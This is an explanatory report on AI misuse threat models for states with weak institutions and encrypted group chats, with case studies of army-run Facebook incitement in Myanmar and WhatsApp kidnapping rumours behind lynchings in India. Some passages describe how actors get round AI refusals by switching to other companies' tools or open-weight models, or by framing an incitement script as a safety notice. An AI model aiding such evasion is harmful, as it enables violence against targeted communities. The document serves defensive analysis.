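# AI misuse in states with weak institutions and closed messaging networks

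## What a misuse threat model assumes about the state and the network

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to harm people, for example to run scams, write malicious code or fabricate a politician's voice. Companies and governments prepare for it by writing threat models, which are structured accounts of who might cause a harm, with what means, by what route, and what stands in the way. Much of the research behind these threat models looks at rich countries. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review which found that English-language work on AI and disinformation concentrates on events in the United States and pays little attention to Africa.

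Many other states have weak institutions, meaning police, courts, regulators, election bodies and press that cannot reliably enforce rules or establish facts across the whole territory. In many of them, news travels by closed messaging, meaning private chats and groups on apps such as WhatsApp that outsiders cannot search or view. In Myanmar, India and Ethiopia, Facebook posts and WhatsApp rumours preceded killings before generative AI (software that produces text, images and sound on request) was common. In Syria in 2025, a fabricated voice recording triggered killings. Armed groups in Mali and Nigeria now use AI tools.

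### The five parts of a threat model

In a hypothetical case, a militia wants a rival community out of a market town. One of its members uses AI to clone the district police chief's voice and records a false warning that men from that community have attacked a bus and will attack the town that night. The member posts the recording in three WhatsApp groups at four in the afternoon, and by nine a crowd has set fire to the community's houses.

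A threat model splits this story into five parts. The actor is the militia. AI adds a clone of the police chief's voice. The channel is the three groups, plus everyone their members pass the recording to. The fourth part is who could intervene and how fast. Those people are the company whose tool cloned the voice, a group member who doubts the recording, the real police chief, the local radio station, and a patrol that can reach the houses before nine. The harm is the fire and any deaths and flight that follow.

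Uplift, the usual term for what AI adds, is the difference between what an actor can do with AI and what the same actor could do without it. The militia could have typed the rumour, so the cloned voice counts as uplift only to the extent that it draws out people who would have stayed home after reading a typed version. Timing also matters, because a fact-checker who exposes the recording the next morning does useful work, but too late to help the people whose houses burned.

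### The defences that AI companies describe

OpenAI's published rules are detailed enough to trace each defence to the institution behind it. The company handles the largest dangers through a separate process, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version focuses on "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The burning of a street of houses would fall far below that threshold. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risk scenarios and threat models for its most advanced systems, uses the same term. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the *Preparedness Framework* process and assigned it to the company's rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

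So only the everyday defences described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) would apply to the militia's recording. The company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. Automated systems scan conversations and flag some for trained staff, who read them in context and ban accounts that break the rules. Where staff see an imminent and credible risk to others, they notify the police.

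Refusal needs no outside institution, so of these defences it transfers most easily from one country to another. It works only if the actor uses a model that refuses and the model recognises the request as harmful. This can happen. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that actors may use different AI models at different points in their work, and OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russia-origin operation, aimed at Africa and the UK, that returned after an earlier exposure and tried other companies' tools for its videos. No company is in a position to monitor the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their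 own machine. The militia's script also looks harmless as a request, because a police chief telling residents to stay alert tonight sounds like a public safety message.

A ban depends on reviewers who understand the language and the local quarrel, and on some way to recognise a banned person who returns. A Canadian case shows how this can fail even in favourable conditions. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned an account in June 2025 after automated detection and human review. Staff saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not tell the police. The account's owner later carried out the killings at Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police released the name. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community. By the time of the letter,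 the company had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and would have referred this one under the new criteria. It also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police.

Police referral relies on a force that responds, has jurisdiction, can reach the suspect and will not abuse the information. Canada has such a force, and its ministers can summon a company and get written commitments within days. A government that controls half its territory rarely has that influence over a company. In the invented town, a referral might reach an officer who fears the militia or belongs to it. Where security forces are a party to the conflict, giving them a name and a chat history may put the named person in danger instead of protecting a potential victim.

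Takedown relies on a platform where investigators can see the material. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes how staff matched text from banned ChatGPT accounts to posts on X, counted the reactions and concluded that the campaign had hardly spread. X appeared to have suspended some of the accounts on its own. None of this would be possible if the same comments had gone into private groups. Messaging companies can still supply leads, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the investigation of a Cambodia-based scam ring began with a lead from WhatsApp.

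### What weak institutions change

Weak institutions alter the calculation at two points, and the effects pull in opposite directions.

Groups that are already violent may gain less from AI. A militia with rifles, money and experienced commanders does not need a chatbot to learn how to carry out an arson attack, and it has spread rumours for years without cloned voices. The general evidence on uplift is consistent with this. After OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, Nimmo (2025) wrote in the company's report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that such actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not get new offensive abilities from its models. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and its evidence covers only the users it caught. Schroeder and colleagues cite a documented state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detected loss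 of credibility in a survey experiment, which is also a modest form of uplift.

Others expected more. Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors*, a 2024 forecast, suggested that armed groups might use generative AI for recruitment, propaganda free of language errors, intelligence and cyberattacks that had been beyond their skills. The forecast is compatible with the record if AI helps a group most where it is weakest. An insurgency that fights well but has nobody who writes good French could gain a lot from a language model's writing and nothing from its tactical advice. The evidence on Boko Haram's factions and their use of chatbots helps show how far this holds for real insurgents.

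The other effect is that fewer defences stop attempts from causing harm, which can outweigh the smaller uplift, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in a well-policed country four defences (refusal, takedown, press and police) each stop half of the attempts that reach them, so one attempt in sixteen gets through. If AI raises the number of attempts from 100 to 150, harms rise from about six to about nine. In a country where only two of the defences work, one attempt in four gets through. If AI raises attempts there only from 100 to 120, harms rise from 25 to 30. The smaller uplift causes five additional harms instead of three, though 25 of the 30 would have happened without any AI.

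The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats the defences as independent when they tend to fail together. Moderators learn what a slur means from local journalists, and journalists need officials who will confirm or deny an event and police who will protect them afterwards. Studies from Ethiopia and Mali that Schroeder and colleagues review found that pressure on fact-checkers, and difficulty reaching reliable sources, can push verification away from sensitive political claims. Those are the claims most likely to get somebody killed. A state with weak institutions can also still be an active one. The same paper treats Ethiopia as a case of strong state capacity to organise online influence, so the actor in a threat model may be the government itself.

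### How a closed group works

Moderators, researchers and rivals can find a post on a public platform, but WhatsApp, the largest messaging service in the world, uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipients can read a message. Each user's app creates a pair of very long numbers called keys. It sends the public key to WhatsApp's servers and stores the private key only on the phone. When one user writes to another, the two phones combine their keys into a shared secret that nobody else can compute, and the sender's phone scrambles the message with it. WhatsApp's servers carry the scrambled text but can't read it.

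In a group, the sender's phone first sends each member an extra key over those private links, then encrypts each message once for everyone. A group of several hundred people therefore has the same protection as a conversation between two. A forwarded message is encrypted again as a new message. The app attaches a label and a counter so the phone can show that a message has been forwarded many times and apply a forwarding limit (a cap on how many chats a user can forward it to at once, which WhatsApp tightened in India), but the counter is encrypted too.

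WhatsApp can still see metadata, which is information about messages but not their content. It can notice that someone registered an account an hour ago and is already sending messages faster than any human could. It can also see group names, profile pictures and who belongs to which group. These signals are useful against spammers and scam rings, which need many accounts, but they are little help in detecting one real person who posts one recording to three groups he has belonged to for years.

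The company can also read what users report. When a member reports a chat, their phone sends WhatsApp the most recent messages in readable form, so moderation in a closed group starts with a member who objects. In the market town, the three groups are made up of neighbours who share a language, a faith and a fear of the people across the road. They believe the police chief and are grateful for the warning, so nobody reports it.

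Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) add two complications in *Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech*. Services differ in how much they encrypt; Telegram's ordinary groups, for example, are not end-to-end encrypted. Encryption also protects a message only in transit, so it does not help once an official has seized the phone and opened the chat. This often happens to the people who most need privacy, such as dissidents, journalists and minorities. Alphonso and colleagues conclude that removing encryption would not solve extreme speech, and their case is strongest where the police are part of the danger.

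### Who hears the message

Many people in these countries never see a WhatsApp group because they are offline. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates in *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) that 36% of people in the Africa region use the internet, compared with 74% worldwide and 23% in low-income countries. The 2025 averages for the Arab States and Asia-Pacific were 70% and 77%, so limited reach is mainly an African constraint. The latest release (ITU, 2026) gives 76% worldwide and 32% in low-income countries, but the ITU revises its older estimates every year, so part of the rise may be a correction.

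Lack of signal is no longer the main reason many Africans don't use mobile internet. According to the GSMA, the mobile industry's association, broadband networks cover 92% of Africans, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device. allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) lists the cost of devices, limited skills and a lack of local content among the barriers.

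*How Africans get their news is changing*, an Afrobarometer survey of 38 countries in 2024 and 2025, found that 59% of people get news from radio at least a few times a week, 53% from television and 50% from social media. Radio is also the most accessible source for women, rural residents and poorer people. Its lead is shrinking. Across 28 countries surveyed since 2014, regular listening fell by ten percentage points in a decade. The social media figure is higher than the ITU's 36% online, but Afrobarometer interviews only adults and includes some North African countries that the ITU counts among the Arab States.

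Limited connectivity reduces a rumour's direct reach, but the rumour can still spread beyond the network where it began. Schroeder and colleagues borrow the idea of a two-step flow from 1950s sociology, in which media reach a small, attentive group who then pass the content to everyone else. In much of Africa the connected minority includes journalists, teachers, civil servants and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio talk shows and conversation. Clues that might reveal a fake, such as an unknown sender or a glitch in the sound, can be lost along the way. A correction on a website may never reach the people who heard the rumour offline.

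Ohamadike (2026), in *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, describes how listeners send audio clips by WhatsApp to community radio producers, who sometimes broadcast them unverified during call-in programmes. A few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, and the clip only has to fool one producer on a deadline. AI-made audio is already in circulation. During Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, a deepfake went viral in which the opposition candidate Atiku Abubakar appeared to discuss rigging the vote. The full chain from synthetic clip to rural broadcast to violence is still a forecast. Neither Ohamadike nor Schroeder and colleagues measure how often fakes pass from phones to radio, and whether a fake spreads also depends on how careful individual presenters and imams are.

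### False messages and dangerous messages

Radio has carried calls to murder without help from AI. Ohamadike recalls that in Rwanda in 1994, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines named individual Tutsis on air and directed killers to roadblocks. An international tribunal later convicted founders of the station of public incitement to commit genocide. Much of what the station broadcast was vicious falsehood, but a name or the location of a roadblock can be accurate.

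Disinformation is false material that people spread knowingly, and misinformation is false material that they spread because they believe it. Incitement is speech that urges or is likely to cause violence against a person or group, whether or not it is false. In *On WhatsApp, Rumours, and Lynchings* (2019), the Indian legal scholar Chinmayi Arun separates the problem of disinformation in WhatsApp rumours from that of incitement to violence, and argues that the rumours behind India's lynchings belong more properly under incitement.

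Changing one fact in the invented case shows why the two should be kept apart. Suppose that men from the rival community really did attack a bus, and the real police chief really did record a warning. A militia member forwards the genuine recording and adds a line saying where the community lives. The crowd still comes, even though every word is true. Some incitement, such as a call to assemble, makes no factual claim at all. In June 2023, right-wing groups in Kolhapur, in western India, used WhatsApp statuses to rally people for a protest aimed at Muslims, and violence followed.

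Each category needs its own defenders. A fact-check, an AI label or a test for a cloned voice can counter a falsehood. These are useless or harmful against the genuine recording, because a careful fact-checker would have to confirm that it is real. A patrol, an elder whom the crowd respects, or a radio presenter who declines to read out the address might help. Whether a message incites people depends on these local conditions. In a town with a trusted police station and no militia, the same recording might lead people to lock their doors.

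Incitement is harder to police because someone has to judge consequences as well as facts. Alphonso and colleagues note that governments can turn the language of hate speech against their critics. Where courts are weak, nobody independent reviews the decision, so a minister may well be able to get an opposition leader's accurate account of an army massacre taken off the air by calling it "incitement".

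## Myanmar, 2012 to 2018: incitement on Facebook

In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in a largely Buddhist country, and drove about 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. While its soldiers burned villages, the army also ran covert Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya. Generative AI played no part in the campaign. The authorities who should have stopped the incitement were producing it, and Facebook employed very few people who could read Burmese.

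### One app for a whole country

Hatred of the Rohingya predated the spread of mobile phones in Myanmar. Governments had denied most Rohingya citizenship for decades, and in June and October 2012 two waves of violence hit Rakhine State, in the west, where most of them lived. A government inquiry counted 192 dead and 8,614 destroyed houses. More than 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya, had to flee. The government called the violence a clash between communities, but the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) concluded that the attacks were planned, and that a Rakhine political party, monks' organisations and some officials had led a hate campaign for months through publications, rallies and a boycott of Muslim shops.

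In 2009, less than 1% of Myanmar's population had a smartphone or home internet, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy BSR. The country opened up in 2011 and then liberalised its telecoms market. By January 2018, about 20 million people used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet at all. Most phones came with the app already installed. Shop owners often set up the customer's account as well, and some later used the login details for extortion. People usually passed on a post by copying and pasting its text instead of pressing the share button, so the copies would have stayed up after a moderator deleted the original.

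These new users had grown up under censorship, in what BSR calls a "rumor-filled society", and many could not tell a news page from an imitation of one. Reuters' *Inside Facebook's Myanmar Operation* (2018) describes Facebook posts, collected by journalists and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, that called Rohingya and other Muslims dogs, maggots and rapists and urged readers to shoot them. Almost all were in Burmese, and some had been online for six years, even though Facebook's rules already banned such language.

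### The army's covert pages

Much of this material came from ordinary users, politicians and nationalist monks, but some came from soldiers who hid their identities. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel worked in shifts from bases near the capital. They ran fake accounts, news pages and celebrity pages, and posted inflammatory comments at the hours when most people were online. The report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic highly secretive Facebook campaign* reproduces, relied on five people who asked for anonymity.

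Stronger evidence came more than five years later from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines 43 pages as they stood between July and December 2017. Most showed no outward link to the army, and some covered celebrity news and popular culture. Investigators counted 10,485 items of hate speech on the pages, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*. Dawn reported that the pages shared administrators and editors, regularly posted from the same internet addresses as the military, and often carried identical material within minutes of each other. Outsiders cannot see administrator or internet address records, but Facebook had begun supplying preserved data to the IIMM by August 2020.

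A language model could now write most of what the army's officers wrote in shifts, which would be a real help to an army with fewer staff to spare. It would probably help less with attracting an audience, which the army did by posting celebrity news.

### The killings and expulsion of 2017

In early August 2017 the army began flying soldiers from two light infantry divisions into Rakhine State. On 25 August the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), a small and poorly armed insurgent group, attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing twelve members of the security forces. The army's response began within hours and spread to hundreds of villages. Soldiers typically arrived before dawn, set fire to houses and shot at the people who ran out. They raped women and girls on a massive scale.

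The UN mission considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. Its investigators used satellite images and testimony to find that fire and other destruction had hit at least 392 villages, 40% of all settlements in northern Rakhine, but not neighbouring Buddhist settlements. By mid-August 2018 nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

On 2 September 2017 the commander-in-chief, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, wrote in a Facebook post about the operation that "the Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job" that earlier governments had failed to solve. "Bengali" is the usual official term for the Rohingya and implies that they are foreigners. The UN mission treated the post as evidence of intent when it called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

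### What the UN mission and BSR found

The mission's report is mainly about soldiers and devotes one paragraph to its finding on Facebook. The investigators called the platform "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described its response as slow and ineffective, though improved in the months before the report. They regretted that Facebook could not supply figures for Myanmar alone. They also criticised the government for echoing the hatred in milder language and creating a climate in which it thrived.

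BSR consulted about 60 people in Myanmar between May and September 2018, in addition to Facebook staff. It found that a minority of users were exploiting Facebook to incite violence offline, and that local groups considered the platform's rules largely sound but poorly enforced. It also observed that the platform and its rules depended on assumptions, such as the rule of law, that did not hold in Myanmar. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR's assignment did not include evaluating how well Facebook enforced its rules.

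Facebook presented BSR's assessment as an admission of fault. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), Warofka, a Facebook product policy manager, wrote that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) says that newspapers reported an admission of fault that is hard to find in BSR's own text. BSR warned readers not to overestimate Facebook's link to the abuses, and quoted an interviewee who thought that "the context is the problem".

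Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people who reviewed posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. By August 2018, a year after the killings began, there were 60, or about one for every 330,000 users. By November 2018 there were 99, or about one for every 200,000. Facebook had a similar shortage in Ethiopia from 2020, across more languages.

Reviewers also received few reports. In an August 2018 statement quoted by Global Voices, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow" and blamed the low rate of reporting in Burmese on faulty tools, font problems and users' unfamiliarity with its rules. Most phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese text in a system called Zawgyi, while the rest of the world had standardised on Unicode. The mismatch garbled text on some screens and made it harder for software to recognise slurs.

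### The chain messages of September 2017

Private messages were harder to find than public posts, which anyone who read Burmese could see. In early September 2017, about two weeks after the ARSA attacks, two warnings spread through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging app. Buddhists received a warning that Muslims were preparing a jihad for 11 September, and Muslims received one that Buddhist nationalists were preparing to move against them on the same day.

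Local civil society groups that tracked hate speech emailed their contacts at Facebook about the messages on 9 September. They said the messages had already been circulating widely for three days, and that more than four days passed before word of them reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

In April 2018 Zuckerberg told the news site Vox that Facebook's systems had detected people sending alarming messages to both sides and had stopped the messages. Six Myanmar organisations, including the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, replied in an open letter that they had detected the messages themselves. They wrote that Messenger had no button in Myanmar for reporting a message, and that they had needed personal contacts with senior staff to get a response. They added that many recipients did not know the sender, a pattern Facebook's own data should have revealed. The groups blamed the messages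 for widespread fear and at least three violent incidents, though nobody died. Zuckerberg emailed an apology for not making their role clear, and they called his answer inadequate.

The groups' account is more convincing. Facebook never published evidence that its software had flagged the problem first, and the missing button would explain why it heard so late. The groups were still somewhat exasperated when BSR visited. One interviewee complained that it felt "as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us", without the resources to do it.

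The New York Times later reported, citing two people, that military intelligence had sent both warnings to make each side feel it needed the army's protection.

Facebook could read and block the messages once somebody pointed them out, because Messenger did not encrypt ordinary chats end to end in 2017. Fact-checking was of limited use, because nobody could disprove a warning about 11 September until that day had passed. Such a warning can also be self-fulfilling, since neighbours who see each other gathering weapons in self-defence have a new reason to be afraid. Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reproduces the UN mission's recommendation that platforms apply human rights law to messaging services as well as public posts, while respecting users' privacy.

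### Did Facebook cause the violence?

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN mission, said social media had played a "determining role", Time reported. The mission dropped that phrase from its final report six months later and called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts and messages had led to violence. BSR also described the relationship as "not fully understood". Scholars nonetheless still cite Darusman's phrase as the UN's finding.

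The economist Tähtinen (2024), in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, tested the claim for Myanmar itself. Because most people there went online by phone, and mainly through Facebook, Tähtinen used mobile coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook. Areas with access did not have more conflict, or more intense conflict, than areas without it, except in the region of the Rohingya crisis, where suggestive evidence linked access to a slightly higher probability of conflict. A 2021 draft of the paper had reported that access reduced conflict on average.

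The comparison between covered and uncovered areas is good evidence against the idea that Facebook set off violence wherever it arrived, but weaker evidence about 2017. It can detect a local effect, such as a mob that forms after reading a post, but would miss an effect on the whole country at once. The soldiers who attacked the villages included divisions flown in from elsewhere under orders, and their commanders did not need villagers in Rakhine to be online. The pages could, however, have made the operation popular. The UN mission noted that the army had used the crisis to cast itself as protector of the nation, and that its standing among the Buddhist majority had risen. That is consistent with an effect of propaganda, though television, sermons and the ARSA attacks also encouraged support for the army.

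Evidence from other countries is stronger on timing. *Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, PNAS Nexus, 2025) analyses 22.4 million posts from Koo, an Indian network popular with Hindu nationalists. It compares the daily proportion of posts, likes and reposts carrying two kinds of hashtag with 99 recorded attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten northern and central states between September 2020 and February 2022. One kind praised the god Ram in a phrase that attackers have also used as a battle cry. The other invoked Kabir, a 15th-century saint whom both Hindus and Muslims can claim.

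Attacks were more frequent the day after the Ram hashtags took a larger share of activity, and less frequent the day after the Kabir hashtags did. In the preferred model, a move from none of the day's activity to all of it is associated with 0.163 more attacks per state per day for the Ram hashtags and 0.489 fewer for the Kabir hashtags. A ten-point rise in the Ram share would therefore go with about 0.016 extra attacks per state per day, nearly doubling the average of about 0.019.

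Schutte and colleagues tested the result in several ways. Cricket hashtags did not predict attacks, and attacks did not predict the hashtags. The link appeared only after India's ruling party had endorsed Koo and its supporters had joined. It also weakened during internet outages unrelated to unrest, which is hard to explain if newspapers or a general bad mood were driving both the posts and the attacks. The study is observational and cannot prove cause, and it covers one small network that has since closed.

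Its most useful finding for Myanmar is that most of the Ram posts were neither hate speech nor false, so neither a moderator nor a fact-checker would have had grounds to act on them. Schutte and colleagues also review experiments in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a time. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off it during the commemoration of a genocide came away with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than people who stayed on, though a later study did not find the same effect elsewhere. Together, these studies support the claim that social media can add to violence where tension is already high and someone is working to exploit it, but that it does not do so everywhere.

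### What changed afterwards

In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 individuals and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing and the army's television network, and removed 52 pages and 18 accounts. Facebook had usually responded to misinformation by making it less prominent, but in July it began deleting misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. Warofka reported that in the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar and found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017. The percentage excludes posts that neither software nor users caught.

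The improvement did not last, or did not go far enough. The Star's *Hate speech in Myanmar continues to thrive on Facebook* (2021) describes internal documents showing that the company still had trouble detecting such material. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports the most recent test. Its researchers found 232 hateful Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026, more than half of them about the Rohingya, and waited a month. By then 132 were gone, some perhaps because the users who posted them had deleted them. The researchers reported the other 100. Facebook removed three, then 13 more after appeals, leaving 84 online. The sample is not representative, and it excludes the most dangerous posts because the researchers reported those at once.

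The same researchers point to the January 2025 announcement by Meta, Facebook's parent company, that it would do less proactive moderation globally. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Nobody has shown how the policy change affected Myanmar, because Meta publishes no figures by country. The UN mission complained about the same gap in 2018.

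Rohingya refugees sued Facebook for $150 billion in late 2021, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the refugees asked for Burmese law to apply instead. Another group complained to Ireland's National Contact Point, an office that hears grievances against multinationals but cannot order compensation, according to the timeline in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar human rights assessment of Facebook reveals company not doing enough*. No payment from either the lawsuit or the complaint had been reported by late 2026. Amnesty International (2022) argued that Meta owes the Rohingya a remedy whether or not a court orders one. Proceedings over the atrocities themselves continue at the International Court of Justice and the International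 Criminal Court.

### When the state is the inciter

Facebook's rules in 2018 allowed it to notify law enforcement of a genuine risk of physical harm. In Myanmar the commander-in-chief chose the minister of home affairs, and the UN mission listed the police among the perpetrators in Rakhine. A warning about an anti-Rohingya page might have reached the person who ran it. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) analyses pages that Facebook took down that year and attributed to members of the police.

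Referral could also have endangered the people it was meant to protect. At least 61 people faced prosecution for online speech in the year to May 2017, often under a vaguely worded telecoms law. A court also convicted two Reuters journalists who had investigated a massacre of Rohingya. The UN mission found that none of the eight official inquiries it examined, all set up since 2012, had led to a prosecution for gross abuses.

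That left Facebook to act on its own judgement, which brought other problems. BSR heard that opening an office in Myanmar would bring reviewers closer to events, but would also give the government staff to threaten and equipment to seize. BSR doubted whether Facebook could have banned the generals if it had had employees there. DFRLab notes that activists also criticised Facebook for banning ARSA and other armed groups while letting the army keep using the platform.

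The remaining recipient for evidence was outside the country. Facebook preserved the data from the pages it removed in 2018 and, by August 2020, was passing some of it to the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). This works for prosecutors and avoids the police, but it is far too slow to protect a village. The IIMM published its analysis of the army's pages in March 2024, more than six years after the expulsion of the Rohingya.

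## India, 2017 to 2018: kidnapping rumours and WhatsApp's forwarding limits

In India in 2017 and 2018, rumours that led to killings spread mostly through private messages, unlike the Myanmar army's hate campaign, which ran on public pages. Ordinary people warned relatives and neighbours on WhatsApp about gangs of child kidnappers, and crowds attacked strangers they took for kidnappers. The warnings did not require generative AI. The killings prompted WhatsApp to limit how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, and this is still its main way of slowing viral messages.

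### Five deaths in Rainpada

On the morning of Sunday 1 July 2018, five men got off a bus in Rainpada, a village in the Dhule district of Maharashtra, in western India. They had come about 300 miles from Solapur to attend a market. They belonged to the Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi, a nomadic community whose members live mostly on alms. They sat down under a tree to eat and gave a biscuit to a young girl.

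A local police inspector, Hemant Patil, later explained to a reporter why that was enough to get them killed. For about a week, WhatsApp messages had warned people in the area that kidnappers were entering villages to snatch children, according to the account the Pulitzer Center published. One version added that the gangs sold the children's kidneys and hearts. Patil played a video that officers believed had stoked the fear. In it, a narrator tells parents to be vigilant while photographs show dead children laid out in rows. The photographs are genuine, but they show victims of the chemical attack on Ghouta, Syria, in August 2013. Elsewhere in India that year, people forwarded convincing forgeries of local police bulletins, which served the same purpose as the cloned police chief in the invented market town.

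A crowd gathered around the five men and demanded to know who they were and where they had come from. Some people began to beat them. Bystanders got the men into the village council's office and locked them in to protect them. Over the next 40 minutes the crowd outside grew into the thousands. A few people tried to calm it, but others broke in and beat all five men to death with fists, sticks and office furniture.

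Police set out from Pimpalner, about 25 miles away, just after eleven o'clock and took almost an hour to arrive. By then the men were dead, and villagers wanted to burn the bodies. The crowd formed in less time than the journey took, so police would probably have arrived too late even if they had left when the bystanders locked the door. They arrested 28 people, many of whom they identified from onlookers' phone videos. All 28 denied taking part.

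### Thin policing in a strong state

The Indian government kept no tally of such killings. IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet, counted 33 people killed in 69 incidents of mob violence between January 2017 and July 2018, and officials estimated more than two dozen deaths. By IndiaSpend's count, at least 36 of the 69 attacks killed nobody. The count does not establish that a WhatsApp message preceded every attack.

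Mob killings over other accusations had begun earlier. *WhatsApp Vigilantes* (Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, 2019) reports more than a hundred lynchings since 2015. In many of them, the attackers accused Muslims, Christians, Dalits (the lowest group in the caste hierarchy) or Adivasis (members of indigenous communities) of killing or smuggling cows, which many Hindus hold sacred.

India holds competitive elections and its courts can compel a foreign company to act, so it may seem an odd case to set beside Myanmar. Days after the Rainpada killings, the IT ministry wrote to WhatsApp's management to express its "deep disapproval", and the company replied the same day. Within three weeks it announced new limits on forwarding. In August, after a warning from the Supreme Court, it appointed an officer to handle Indian complaints, though the officer worked from the United States. India was WhatsApp's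 largest market, with more than 200 million users, and the company was waiting for Indian regulators to approve its payments service. Myanmar's civil society groups had no such leverage when they emailed Facebook.

None of it reached Rainpada in time, however. A state can have strong institutions in its capital and weak ones in a village an hour's drive from the nearest available officers. A threat model that rates whole countries as strong or weak would miss this. Critics told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the government was using WhatsApp as a scapegoat for weak policing, caste divisions and nationalist rhetoric. The government demanded that WhatsApp identify whoever first sent a harmful message, which later became a legal duty of traceability. In Rainpada, that would have helped detectives after the killings but would not have brought the police any sooner.

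### Why people passed the rumours on

WhatsApp responded partly by trying to teach people to recognise rumours. It bought newspaper advertisements in 11 languages, ran radio and television campaigns and launched a digital literacy course. This approach assumes that people forward rumours because they don't know how to recognise them. Banaji and colleagues at the London School of Economics (LSE) challenged that assumption before field trials tested such lessons directly.

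Between November 2018 and August 2019, researchers interviewed experts and ran focus groups in the large states of Karnataka, Maharashtra, Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh. The groups included men and women, city dwellers and villagers, and literate and illiterate people, with a range of political views. The researchers also analysed the texts, pictures and videos that people forwarded. They concluded that in most cases people spread the false material behind mob violence more out of prejudice and ideology than out of ignorance or digital illiteracy. The users most likely to share it were young or middle-aged Hindu men from the upper and middle castes who were comfortable with technology. Dalits, Muslims and rural women with few digital skills were less likely to pass it on.

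Banaji and colleagues acknowledged that this finding fits Rainpada badly. They found that people who forwarded rumours about child snatchers and organ thieves acted from a general mistrust of strangers and strong trust in the group where the message appeared. Some thought it a civic duty to pass on a warning, even an unverified one. Others wanted to be the local expert who heard things first, and some older users believed whatever a respected acquaintance sent them. The main finding therefore describes violence against particular communities, such as attacks over cows, better than it describes the kidnapping panic. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because the Rainpada victims came from a nomadic community of alms-seekers, whom villagers may have mistrusted long before any video arrived.

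The study's focus groups could reveal motives that a survey would miss, but they could not measure how common each motive was, so "most cases" is the researchers' judgement and not a statistic. Participants may also have hidden their reasons when discussing lynching in front of neighbours. WhatsApp funded the study through a research award, and the conclusion that prejudice was more to blame than the app is convenient for the company. Banaji and colleagues also made less convenient recommendations. They wanted WhatsApp to let users share a message with only one group at a time, at least during elections and other tense periods, and to fast-track reports about kidnapping rumours.

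Participants said repeatedly that their trust in a message depended more on who forwarded it than on how plausible it looked, and that respect for the sender often stopped them from reporting something they doubted. Because WhatsApp relies on those reports, it is least likely to see the rumours that the most trusted people forward. Forwarding limits do not depend on users doubting or reporting a message.

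### How the limits tightened

WhatsApp started labelling forwarded messages in July 2018 to show recipients that the sender had not written them. On 19 July it started testing a lower forwarding limit (WhatsApp, *More changes to forwarding*, 2018). A spokesperson told Poynter (2018) that the limit was 20 chats worldwide and five in India, where people forwarded more than anywhere else. WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos in India. On 21 January 2019 it extended the five-chat limit worldwide.

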